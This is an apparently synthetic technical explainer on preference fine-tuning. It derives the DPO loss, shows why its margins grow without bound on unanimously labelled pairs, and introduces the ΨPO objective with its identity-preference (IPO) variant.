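# Unbounded margins in preference fine-tuning and the identity-preference (IPO) loss

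## What do preference losses train, and what is the margin?

In preference fine-tuning, developers train a language model on comparisons between responses instead of on responses to imitate. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of three kinds of training that make a raw text predictor useful, alongside supervised fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference fine-tuning mostly adds style and tone, along with qualities that people recognise more easily than they can write down.

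*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, a loss that trains a model directly on comparisons between responses. According to Lambert, developers of leading models still use losses of this family extensively because they are simple. But *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) argued that the DPO loss has no finite optimum on typical data. It proposed a general objective, ΨPO, and a squared loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). Unlike DPO, IPO is meant to bound each comparison's margin, which is how much training has increased the log-probability of the better response relative to that of the worse one.

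### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses. The response that a rater marked as better is the chosen one, $y_w$ (w for winner), and the other is the rejected one, $y_l$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

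That preference is a single bit, so it doesn't show whether the rater chose the winning response for the name, the caveat or the greater length, how much better that response was, or how many other raters would have disagreed.

Some pairs involve no human rater. Lambert reports that for two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took every chosen response from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, so the label depends only on which model wrote the response.

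Azar and colleagues write $p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for the probability that a randomly picked rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, so each label in the dataset is one draw from that probability. They write $\mu$ for the distribution from which both responses in a pair are sampled. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, $\mu$ is the starting model, which writes two responses to each prompt for people to label. In practice, people would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from another model. For example, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's 170,000 helpful-and-harmless dialogues, which contain responses from a large model they could not identify, so they had to build a stand-in starting model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

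### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into something a model can optimise, one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. Each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one response beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

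$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. If one response scores 1.386 more than the other, the odds in its favour are $e^{1.386} = 4$ to 1, so it wins 80% of the time. Increasing the gap by another 1.386 multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, a win rate of about 94%.

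The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so the absolute level of the scores cannot be learned from comparisons. Liu and colleagues treat this as a limitation of such data, but it is convenient for DPO.

### Two-stage RLHF

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages.

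In stage one, developers fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score for a prompt and a response. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. Then they train it to maximise the probability of the observed labels under Bradley–Terry, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

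In stage two they train the language model itself against those scores. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

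The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses that the policy itself produces, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The weight $\tau$ is the regularisation strength. (DPO papers call it $\beta$.)

The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. Its scores are reliable only for responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that maximises them without restraint can end up producing text that scores well but reads badly. The penalty also preserves variety, since the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF computes this penalty explicitly throughout training. The trainer repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, subtracts $\tau$ times the log-ratio from each response's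 score, and maximises the result with a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO).

### The optimum in closed form

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and DPO rests on it. Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Dividing the objective by $-\tau$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\tau}\right]$$

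Now define a new distribution, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\tau}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

The constant $Z$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. By this definition $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\tau$ equals $\log \pi^*(y) + \log Z$, and substituting that into the quantity above gives

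$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

For a fixed reward, $\tau$ controls how far the optimal policy moves from the reference, and a larger $\tau$ keeps it closer. Suppose that only two responses exist, that the reference policy gives each of them 50%, and that their scores differ by 1.386. With $\tau = 1$, the optimal policy produces the better response 80% of the time. With $\tau = 10$, the odds are $e^{0.1386}$ to one, so the share is about 53%, close to the reference. With $\tau = 0.1$, the odds are $4^{10}$ to one, or roughly a million to one.

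We cannot use the formula directly on a language model because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. RLHF therefore uses PPO instead.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues got around $Z$ by running the formula backwards. Instead of asking which policy is optimal for a given reward, they asked for which reward a given policy would be optimal. Take the logarithm of the closed form, restore the prompt, and solve for the score:

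$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

$Z$ is still there and still intractable. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so the term $\tau \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses. Subtract one score from the other and it cancels:

$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

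Every quantity on the right is a probability that a language model can report for a given text. The last step is to put the policy under training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and to fit it as one would fit a reward model, by making the observed labels as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

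This is the reward-model loss from stage one of RLHF, with the score replaced by $\tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the implicit reward of a response. Fitting the implicit reward already produces the policy that is optimal for it, so stage two and its sampling are not needed.

Rewards of this form can express everything an ordinary reward model can, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Two reward functions that differ by such a shift predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of reward functions related in this way contains exactly one member in the implicit-reward form, assuming that the reference policy gives every response some probability.

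If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model has the same optimum as DPO. Azar and colleagues show that this is true even when preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, as long as some finite set of scores minimises the reward-model loss. They then question whether that condition holds.

### The margin

The expression inside the DPO loss is easier to handle with $\tau$ taken out. What remains is the margin:

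$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The logistic loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\tau h)$, where $\tau h$ is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. At the start of training the policy and the reference are the same model, so $h = 0$ on every pair and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693.

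The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so a log-probability around $-40$ is plausible for a few dozen tokens. In this made-up example, the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of $-42$ and the rejected response $-40$, so it initially favours the rejected one. The table shows three policies that training might produce, with the loss for each at $\tau = 0.1$.

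| | Log-prob., chosen | Log-prob., rejected | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | $h$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −37 | −40 | +5 | 0 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Policy B | −43 | −46 | −1 | −6 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Policy C | −62 | −65 | −20 | −25 | 5 | 0.474 |

Under policy A, the chosen response has become about 150 times as likely and the rejected one's probability hasn't changed, which is what most people expect from preference training. Under policy C, the chosen response has become almost 500 million times less likely. All three policies have the same loss because the loss depends on the policy only through $h$, which is 5 for each.

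Policies like B and C can arise in practice. Lambert notes that training with such losses often lowers the probability of both responses, with the rejected one falling further. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the more general point that DPO acts on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities and does not keep either probability near its value under the reference policy.

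The gradient has the same limitation. For one pair it is

$$-\tau\,\sigma(-\tau h)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front sets the strength of this push and depends only on $h$ and $\tau$. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that pushes the two probabilities apart without this factor, the model's summaries of Reddit posts degenerated into the word "when", repeated line after line.

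### Where did the penalty go?

DPO is derived from an objective with an explicit KL penalty, and the standard view is that it retains the penalty in some form. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference policy. In their appendix code, Rafailov and colleagues label $\tau$ as the strength of the KL penalty. Its default is 0.1, and they use 0.5 for summarisation.

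But the same code contains no KL term. It takes four log-probabilities per pair, subtracts them to get $h$, multiplies by $\tau$ and applies the logistic loss. A KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, and DPO doesn't sample any during training. The pair can't substitute for those samples either. In the example above, the two responses have a total probability below $10^{-17}$ under the reference policy, and the probabilities of all other responses could change in any way without affecting the loss on that pair.

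Rafailov and colleagues measured the divergence in one experiment, in which the model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained with $\tau$ at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, evaluated every 100 steps, and found that DPO earned more reward than PPO at any given KL divergence. This is good evidence that DPO can stay close to the reference on a simple task, but weaker evidence that $\tau$ keeps it there, because they were comparing algorithms and only measured the divergence that resulted.

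At the RLHF optimum, the margin on a pair equals the score difference divided by $\tau$, so a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. For example, a score difference of 1.386 gives a margin of 13.86 at $\tau = 0.1$ but only 2.77 at $\tau = 0.5$. This works because the reward model fixes the score difference before the policy starts to train. In DPO, the score difference isn't fixed in advance. The scores are the policy's own log-ratios times $\tau$, and training fits them to labels that record which response won but not by how much. In the loss, $\tau$ only multiplies $h$, and for a positive margin a larger $\tau$ makes the same departure from the reference count as a better fit. Whether $\tau$ still restrains the policy therefore depends on whether the loss on the data is minimized at a finite $h$.

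## Why does the logistic loss keep widening the margin?

For a single preference pair, the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-\tau h})$, which is another way of writing $-\log\sigma(\tau h)$. Its slope with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d}{dh}\log\big(1+e^{-\tau h}\big) = -\tau\,\sigma(-\tau h)$$

The logistic function is positive everywhere, so this slope is negative at every finite $h$, and a wider margin always lowers the loss. At $\tau = 0.1$ the slope is −0.05 at the start of training, when $h = 0$. It shrinks to about −0.027 at $h = 10$, −0.00067 at $h = 50$ and −0.0000045 at $h = 100$. Because the slope never reaches zero, the loss on this pair has no minimum and only approaches zero as $h$ goes to infinity.

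### Raters who disagree

A finite optimum requires some labels that point the other way. Suppose that many raters compare the same two responses and that a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first. Let $h$ be the margin of the first response over the second. For raters who prefer the second response, the margin has the opposite sign, so the average loss is

$$p\,\log\big(1+e^{-\tau h}\big) + (1-p)\,\log\big(1+e^{\tau h}\big)$$

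The derivative simplifies to $\tau\,(\sigma(\tau h) - p)$. It is zero when $\sigma(\tau h) = p$, which gives

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\tau}$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds.

| Raters who prefer the first response | $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ | $h^*$ at $\tau = 0.1$ | $h^*$ at $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1.39 |
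| 99% | 4.60 | 46.0 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 69.1 | 6.91 |
| 100% | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

As long as some raters disagree, $\tau$ works as the derivation of DPO implies, and making it ten times larger makes the optimal margin ten times smaller. When raters are unanimous, $\tau$ has no effect on the optimum. If we write $u = \tau h$, the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{-u})$, which doesn't contain $\tau$. The labels alone therefore determine the best $u$, and the optimal margin is that $u$ divided by $\tau$. Unanimous labels make the best $u$ infinite, so the margin is infinite for any $\tau$.

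Azar and colleagues likewise point out that if everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, the optimal policy gives $y'$ a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\tau$. They add that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach unanimity. The table shows this too, since going from 99% to 99.9% agreement adds 23 to the optimal margin at $\tau = 0.1$.

### Unanimous labels are the normal case

The $p$ in these formulas is the fraction of labels in the dataset that favor a response, which can differ a lot from the fraction of all raters who would favor it. If each pair has only one label, $p$ is always 1 for the response that won. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect pairs to have one label, or at most a few, in many practical situations.

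A few more labels don't change much. If 80% of all raters would prefer the first response, three labels all agree with probability $0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.52$, five with probability 0.33, and ten with probability 0.11. Whenever they all agree, the loss on the pair has no finite optimum, although the optimum under the true preference is only 13.9 at $\tau = 0.1$.

If four in five raters prefer one response in a pair, a single label has a one in five chance of favouring the other response, and the loss then pushes the margin without limit in the wrong direction. When raters split evenly, a pair with a single label also has an infinite optimum, and its direction depends on which rater labelled it.

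Collecting enough labels to avoid this would be expensive. If raters agreed 80% of the time on each of 30,000 separate pairs, the size of the training sets that Fisch and colleagues used, it would take 47 labels per pair, or about 1.4 million in total, before the expected number of unanimous pairs fell below one. For some datasets, no number of labels would be enough. In the Olmo 3 pairs, the larger model's response is always the chosen one, so labelling the same pair again would give the same result.

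### How fast does the margin grow?

An infinite optimum would matter little if training took forever to move towards it, so the speed is worth working out. Take a prompt with two possible responses and a policy with one free score for each, $s_w$ and $s_l$, whose difference is the log of the ratio between their probabilities. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the scores follow

$$\frac{ds_w}{dt} = \tau\,\sigma(-\tau h), \qquad \frac{ds_l}{dt} = -\tau\,\sigma(-\tau h)$$

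where $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The margin changes at the difference between these two rates:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 2\tau\,\sigma(-\tau h) = \frac{2\tau}{1+e^{\tau h}}$$

Multiply both sides by $1+e^{\tau h}$ and integrate from $h = 0$ at $t = 0$:

$$h + \frac{e^{\tau h}-1}{\tau} = 2\tau t$$

While $\tau h$ is small, the left-hand side is close to $2h$, so the margin grows linearly, as $h \approx \tau t$. Later the exponential dominates and $h \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\log(2\tau^2 t)$, which grows more and more slowly but without bound. Each further doubling of the training time adds about $\log 2 / \tau$ to the margin, or 6.9 at $\tau = 0.1$. At this $\tau$, the margin reaches 10 at $t \approx 136$, 50 at $t \approx 7{,}600$ and 100 at $t \approx 1.1$ million.

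Because $h$ is a logarithm, a margin of 50 multiplies the odds between the two responses by about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

The same equation gives the effect of $\tau$ on a run of fixed length:

| Training time $t$ | $h$ at $\tau = 0.1$ | $h$ at $\tau = 0.5$ | $h$ at $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 26 | 15 |

In the first row, the margin is about three times as wide at $\tau = 0.5$ or $\tau = 1$ as at $\tau = 0.1$, because a larger $\tau$ makes the initial push stronger. In the later rows, a larger $\tau$ produces a much narrower margin, because the push fades once $\tau h$ is well above 1. This probably explains why developers find tuning $\tau$ useful, since larger values do keep the policy closer to the reference over a long enough run. But every margin in the table would grow if training continued. Fisch and colleagues similarly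 say that $\tau$ can limit how fast the optimiser approaches the degenerate solution but doesn't affect where it ends up.

### The exact condition for a finite optimum

So far each response has appeared in only one pair. When responses appear in several pairs, unanimity on each pair is no longer enough to make the margins infinite. Whether they become infinite depends on the pattern of wins and losses across the pairs.

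If every response has its own free score, the DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with implicit rewards as the scores. As *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* recounts, Ford proved in 1957 that this loss reaches its minimum at finite scores if and only if, however the teams are split into two groups, each group beats the other at least once. In DPO, the teams are the responses to a prompt, and a response wins when it is preferred to another.

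If group A never loses to group B, raising every score in A by the same amount leaves the comparisons inside each group unchanged, because they depend only on score differences. Every comparison between the groups fits its label better, and any further increase improves the fit again, so no finite set of scores can be optimal. If instead each group has beaten the other for every possible split, the optimal scores are finite. Were some scores to diverge, a growing gap would open between a high group and a low one. At least one response in the low group has beaten one in the high group, and the loss on that comparison grows in proportion to the gap, which eventually outweighs any gain elsewhere.

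*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition as a property of a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. The optimum is finite, and unique once the overall level of the scores is fixed, exactly when every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

Three responses and three labels are enough to show the difference. Suppose first that the labels form a strict order: $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $a$ beats $c$. Response $a$ never loses, so the split between $a$ and the other two violates Ford's condition. The margins of $a$ over $b$ and of $b$ over $c$ can both grow without limit and still agree with every label, and the loss approaches zero as they grow.

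Now reverse the last label so that $c$ beats $a$, which turns the order into a cycle. Each pair still has one unanimous label, but every response has both a win and a loss, and the arrows lead from each response to every other. The three margins of winner over loser must add up to zero, since they are differences taken around a loop:

$$h_{ab} + h_{bc} + h_{ca} = 0$$

The logistic loss is convex, so under this constraint its average is lowest when all three margins are equal, and therefore zero. The labels contradict each other enough that the optimum is the reference policy itself at every value of $\tau$, with a loss of $\log 2$ per pair.

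In a mixed case, raters might compare $a$ with $b$ three times and prefer $a$ twice, while $c$ loses to both. The margin between $a$ and $b$ then settles at $\mathrm{logit}(2/3)/\tau$, or 6.9 at $\tau = 0.1$, and the probability of $c$ goes to zero.

Preference datasets usually look much more like the strict order than the cycle. Even if raters choose at random, six of the eight possible outcomes of three labels are strict orders, and a single rater who ranks several responses from best to worst always produces one. In the most common format, each response appears in only one pair. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with one label per pair, every policy that minimises the DPO loss on such a dataset has an infinite margin on every pair, for any positive $\tau$. They also show that the loss reaches its lowest value whenever the rejected responses have zero probability and the chosen ones have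 any positive probability. The optimal policies therefore include some that put nearly all their probability on text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

Datasets of disjoint pairs, each labeled once, therefore violate the condition under which Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum.

What about collecting more comparisons? *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that if raters never compare one group of items with another, no amount of data within the groups can rank items across them. Even when a chain of comparisons links all the items, a finite optimum isn't guaranteed. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a bound for that connected case. With $n$ items and at least $L$ labels on every pair that raters compare, a finite optimum exists with a probability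 of at least

$$1 - n(n-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^{L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the ratio between the strengths of the best and the worst item, where an item's strength is the exponential of its score. For four responses with $\kappa = 4$, the formula guarantees a probability of at least 86% at 20 labels per pair. At ten labels the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The true probability is higher than the bound, but the formula shows that the theory of Bradley–Terry estimation is meant for datasets with few items and many repeated comparisons, whereas preference datasets for language models have many items and few repeated comparisons.

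### Separable data

In logistic regression, statisticians call this problem separation. A Bradley–Terry fit is a logistic regression in which each comparison has an input of +1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 for all the rest. Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that the data fall into one of three cases. Under complete separation, as in the strict order, some set of coefficients predicts every label correctly, and scaling them up always improves the fit. Under quasi-complete separation, as in the mixed example above, some fitted probabilities become 0 or 1 and others stay in between. If the data overlap, as in the cycle, all the estimates are finite. On separated data, statistical packages often print an enormous coefficient with an enormous standard error, which statisticians read as a warning.

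Machine learning developers often meet separable data and usually keep training anyway. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses gradient descent on such data for linear models. Its first result is that the weights go to infinity. If some weight vector classifies every example correctly, each example contributes a negative term to the gradient's component along that vector, so the gradient is not zero at any finite point. Gradient descent with a small enough step size must still drive the gradient towards zero, so the weights cannot stay bounded.

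They also found that the weights grow like $\log t$ and the loss falls like $1/t$. This matches the two-response example, where the loss is about $1/(2\tau^2 t)$ late in training. The direction of the weights converges to the max-margin separator, the direction that leaves the widest gap on the hardest example for weights of a given size. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that this limiting direction doesn't depend on the starting point, or on the step size as long as it is small enough.

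That last result is a problem for DPO. In a linear version of DPO, the training pairs alone would determine the final direction of the weights. The reference policy wouldn't affect that direction. Neither would $\tau$, which sets the strength of the attachment to the reference policy, because it multiplies every input by the same factor.

For an image classifier, growing weights are mostly harmless. Soudry and colleagues remark that only the direction of the weights matters for prediction, since doubling them all leaves every predicted class unchanged. They argue that training longer can help even after the held-out loss starts to rise, because the direction is still improving. A DPO policy is different because people use its probabilities to generate text. Doubling all the margins squares the change in the odds between responses, and the KL penalty was supposed to control the size of that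 change.

### Do real networks escape?

A language model can't set the score of each response independently, and its training stops at a finite $t$. These are fair objections to the argument so far, which leaves open what stops the margin from growing in practice and whether that has the same effect as the missing penalty.

#### Early stopping

In practice the margin stays finite because training stops after a finite number of steps. Fisch and colleagues, for example, trained their policies for 10,000 steps with 16 pairs per step, seeing each of their 30,000 pairs about five times. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can add regularisation against this kind of overfitting, and Soudry and colleagues treat it as a source of regularisation separate from the direction that gradient descent favours.

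But a margin that comes from early stopping depends on the length of the run. Training for twice as long doesn't change the optimal margin under the RLHF objective, but it does widen the margins DPO reaches on separable data. Early stopping also ends training at the same time for every pair. The margins that widen most by then are the ones most sensitive to changes in the weights, and that sensitivity may be unrelated to how strongly raters preferred the winner.

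Using a toy model that treats a response as a bag of words, Fisch and colleagues show that no stopping time works well for all pairs. When the two responses in a pair are similar, DPO lowers the probability of the chosen one especially fast. Stopping training early enough to protect those pairs leaves the more distinct pairs underfitted.

The best argument for early stopping relies on held-out data with fresh labels. If 80% of raters prefer the winner, the expected loss on new labels has a finite minimum of about 0.50 at $\tau h = 1.386$. By $\tau h = 5$ it has risen to 1.01, worse than the 0.69 of an untrained policy. A developer who stops when the held-out loss starts to rise would on average get margins of roughly the right size, and $\tau$ would regain some of its meaning. This works only to the extent that held-out margins resemble training margins, and only if the developer monitors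 the loss. Someone who picks the checkpoint with the best ranking accuracy may train well past the loss minimum, since accuracy can keep improving while the loss rises.

#### The learning rate

In the two-response example, the margin depends on the learning rate and the number of steps only through their product. Halving the learning rate halves the margin early in training. Later, it lowers the margin by only 6.9 at $\tau = 0.1$, because the margin by then grows with the logarithm of that product. Lowering the learning rate therefore has the same effect as shortening the run, and it has the same defect when used in place of the penalty.

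How much training time passes in one step depends on the network. For a small step on one pair, the margin changes by approximately

$$\Delta h \approx \eta\,\tau\,\sigma(-\tau h)\,\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla h$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to all the weights. With two free scores, the squared norm is exactly 2. In a language model it sums the effect of every weight on every token in both responses, so the values of $t$ above don't translate into a number of steps.

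How fast the margin grows also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. In the two-response example, the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but Adam would keep moving the scores by nearly the full learning rate, so the margin would grow about linearly for a long time. With thousands of pairs the effect is weaker, because pairs with larger gradients dominate each step. Still, the logarithmic rate applies to plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods also change the direction in which the weights diverge.

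#### Shared parameters

Parameter sharing is the most substantial of these restraints because it can make the optimum finite. For example, suppose training can only make a model's responses longer or shorter, and the dataset has 100 pairs, each containing a long and a short response with the same difference in length. The model then has only one margin to adjust, and if the long response won in 80 of the pairs, the loss on the whole dataset is lowest when that margin is $\mathrm{logit}(0.8)/\tau$. The model effectively pools the 100 pairs, each with a single label, into one pair with 100 labels.

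*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes the general case. If the true preferences follow Bradley–Terry, DPO finds the implicit reward, among those the network can express, that minimizes the KL divergence between predicted and true preferences, weighting each comparison by the number of pairs collected for it. When the network cannot fit all the labels at once, the margins that minimize the loss can be finite.

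This protection disappears once the network is large enough to tell the pairs apart. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) observes that with many more parameters than examples, training data are linearly separable with high probability. The result concerns linear classifiers on random data, so it is only suggestive for a transformer. But a typical language model has billions of parameters, and the DPO dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues had only 170,000 comparisons. If the model can get every training label right by some positive amount, it can usually increase that amount by scaling up its outputs. Mohri and Zhong (2026) similarly argue in *Mind the Gap* that models with unbounded outputs can reach any fixed margin.

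However, they also argue that if something caps a model's score differences, the model cannot reach margins above the cap. They suggest that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that updates only small added matrices, has this effect in practice. After standard DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 58% of test pairs had a score difference above their target. This is some evidence that margins stay modest on new prompts, but weaker evidence of a cap on the training pairs, which the loss acts on directly. A low-rank update limits the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they can move in those directions.

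Even where shared parameters bound the margin, the bound comes from conflicts between labels and from the architecture, not from distance from the reference policy. Because the weights are shared, each update also affects responses that appear in no training pair, and the DPO loss has no term to limit that change.

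## What general objective exposes the weakness?

The infinite margins come from the shape of the logistic loss, but Azar and colleagues traced them further, to the objective from which the loss is derived. Developers usually write that objective in terms of scores, which makes it hard to see how much a given change in raters' preferences changes the objective's value. Azar and colleagues rewrote it in terms of preference probabilities.

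### The ΨPO objective

Suppose the policy answers a prompt with $y$, and we draw a rival response $y'$ from the sampling distribution $\mu$. Raters prefer $y$ with probability $p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)$. ΨPO applies a non-decreasing function $\Psi$ to that probability, averages the result and subtracts the usual penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\Big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

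$\Psi$ determines how much the policy gains when raters prefer its response more often. If $\Psi$ is the identity, going from 50% to 60% is worth as much as going from 89% to 99%. A curved $\Psi$ makes some 10-point increases worth more than others.

Because $\mu$ is fixed, we can average over the rivals in advance. Dropping the prompt again, each response then has a single number attached to it:

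$$g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\Big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\Big]$$

This is the RLHF objective with $g$ in place of the reward, so the closed form derived for RLHF carries over:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{g(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

The optimal margin of $y$ over $y'$ is therefore $(g(y) - g(y'))/\tau$. Because $g$ is an average of values of $\Psi$, it lies between $\Psi(0)$ and $\Psi(1)$. If both are finite, no margin can exceed $(\Psi(1)-\Psi(0))/\tau$, whatever the raters prefer, and doubling $\tau$ halves this limit. If $\Psi$ is unbounded, the margin can be arbitrarily large.

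The problem with DPO comes from $\Psi$, but the penalty can also vary. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Offline Alignment Theoretical Paradigm with Diverse Divergence Constraints*, extend ΨPO to divergences other than KL. They report that using the identity for $\Psi$ and the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the penalty did better than IPO when they fine-tuned GPT-2.

### Which Ψ gives RLHF and DPO?

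The answer is the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, provided that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds function is the inverse of the logistic function, so under Bradley–Terry it just undoes the $\sigma$:

$$\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big) = \Psi\big(\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big) = r(y) - r(y')$$

Averaging over rivals gives

$$g(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[r(y')\big]$$

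The second term is the same for every $y$, so it cancels when we normalise the policy. ΨPO with the log-odds therefore has the same optimal policy as RLHF with reward $r$. With enough labels on every pair, DPO has the same optimum. This is Proposition 1 of Azar and colleagues. Under Bradley–Terry, the optimum also doesn't depend on $\mu$, so it doesn't matter how often the raters saw each rival, as long as they saw all of them.

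### What the log-odds reward

The table compares what a policy gains from four improvements in how often raters prefer its response over some rival.

| Change in preference | Gain with the identity | Gain with the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.4 | 2.20 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.009 | 2.31 |
| 99.9% to 100% | 0.001 | ∞ |

With the log-odds, moving from 99% to 99.9% counts slightly more than moving from 50% to 90%, although it affects only nine raters in a thousand instead of four hundred. Azar and colleagues say that this "may be undesirable".

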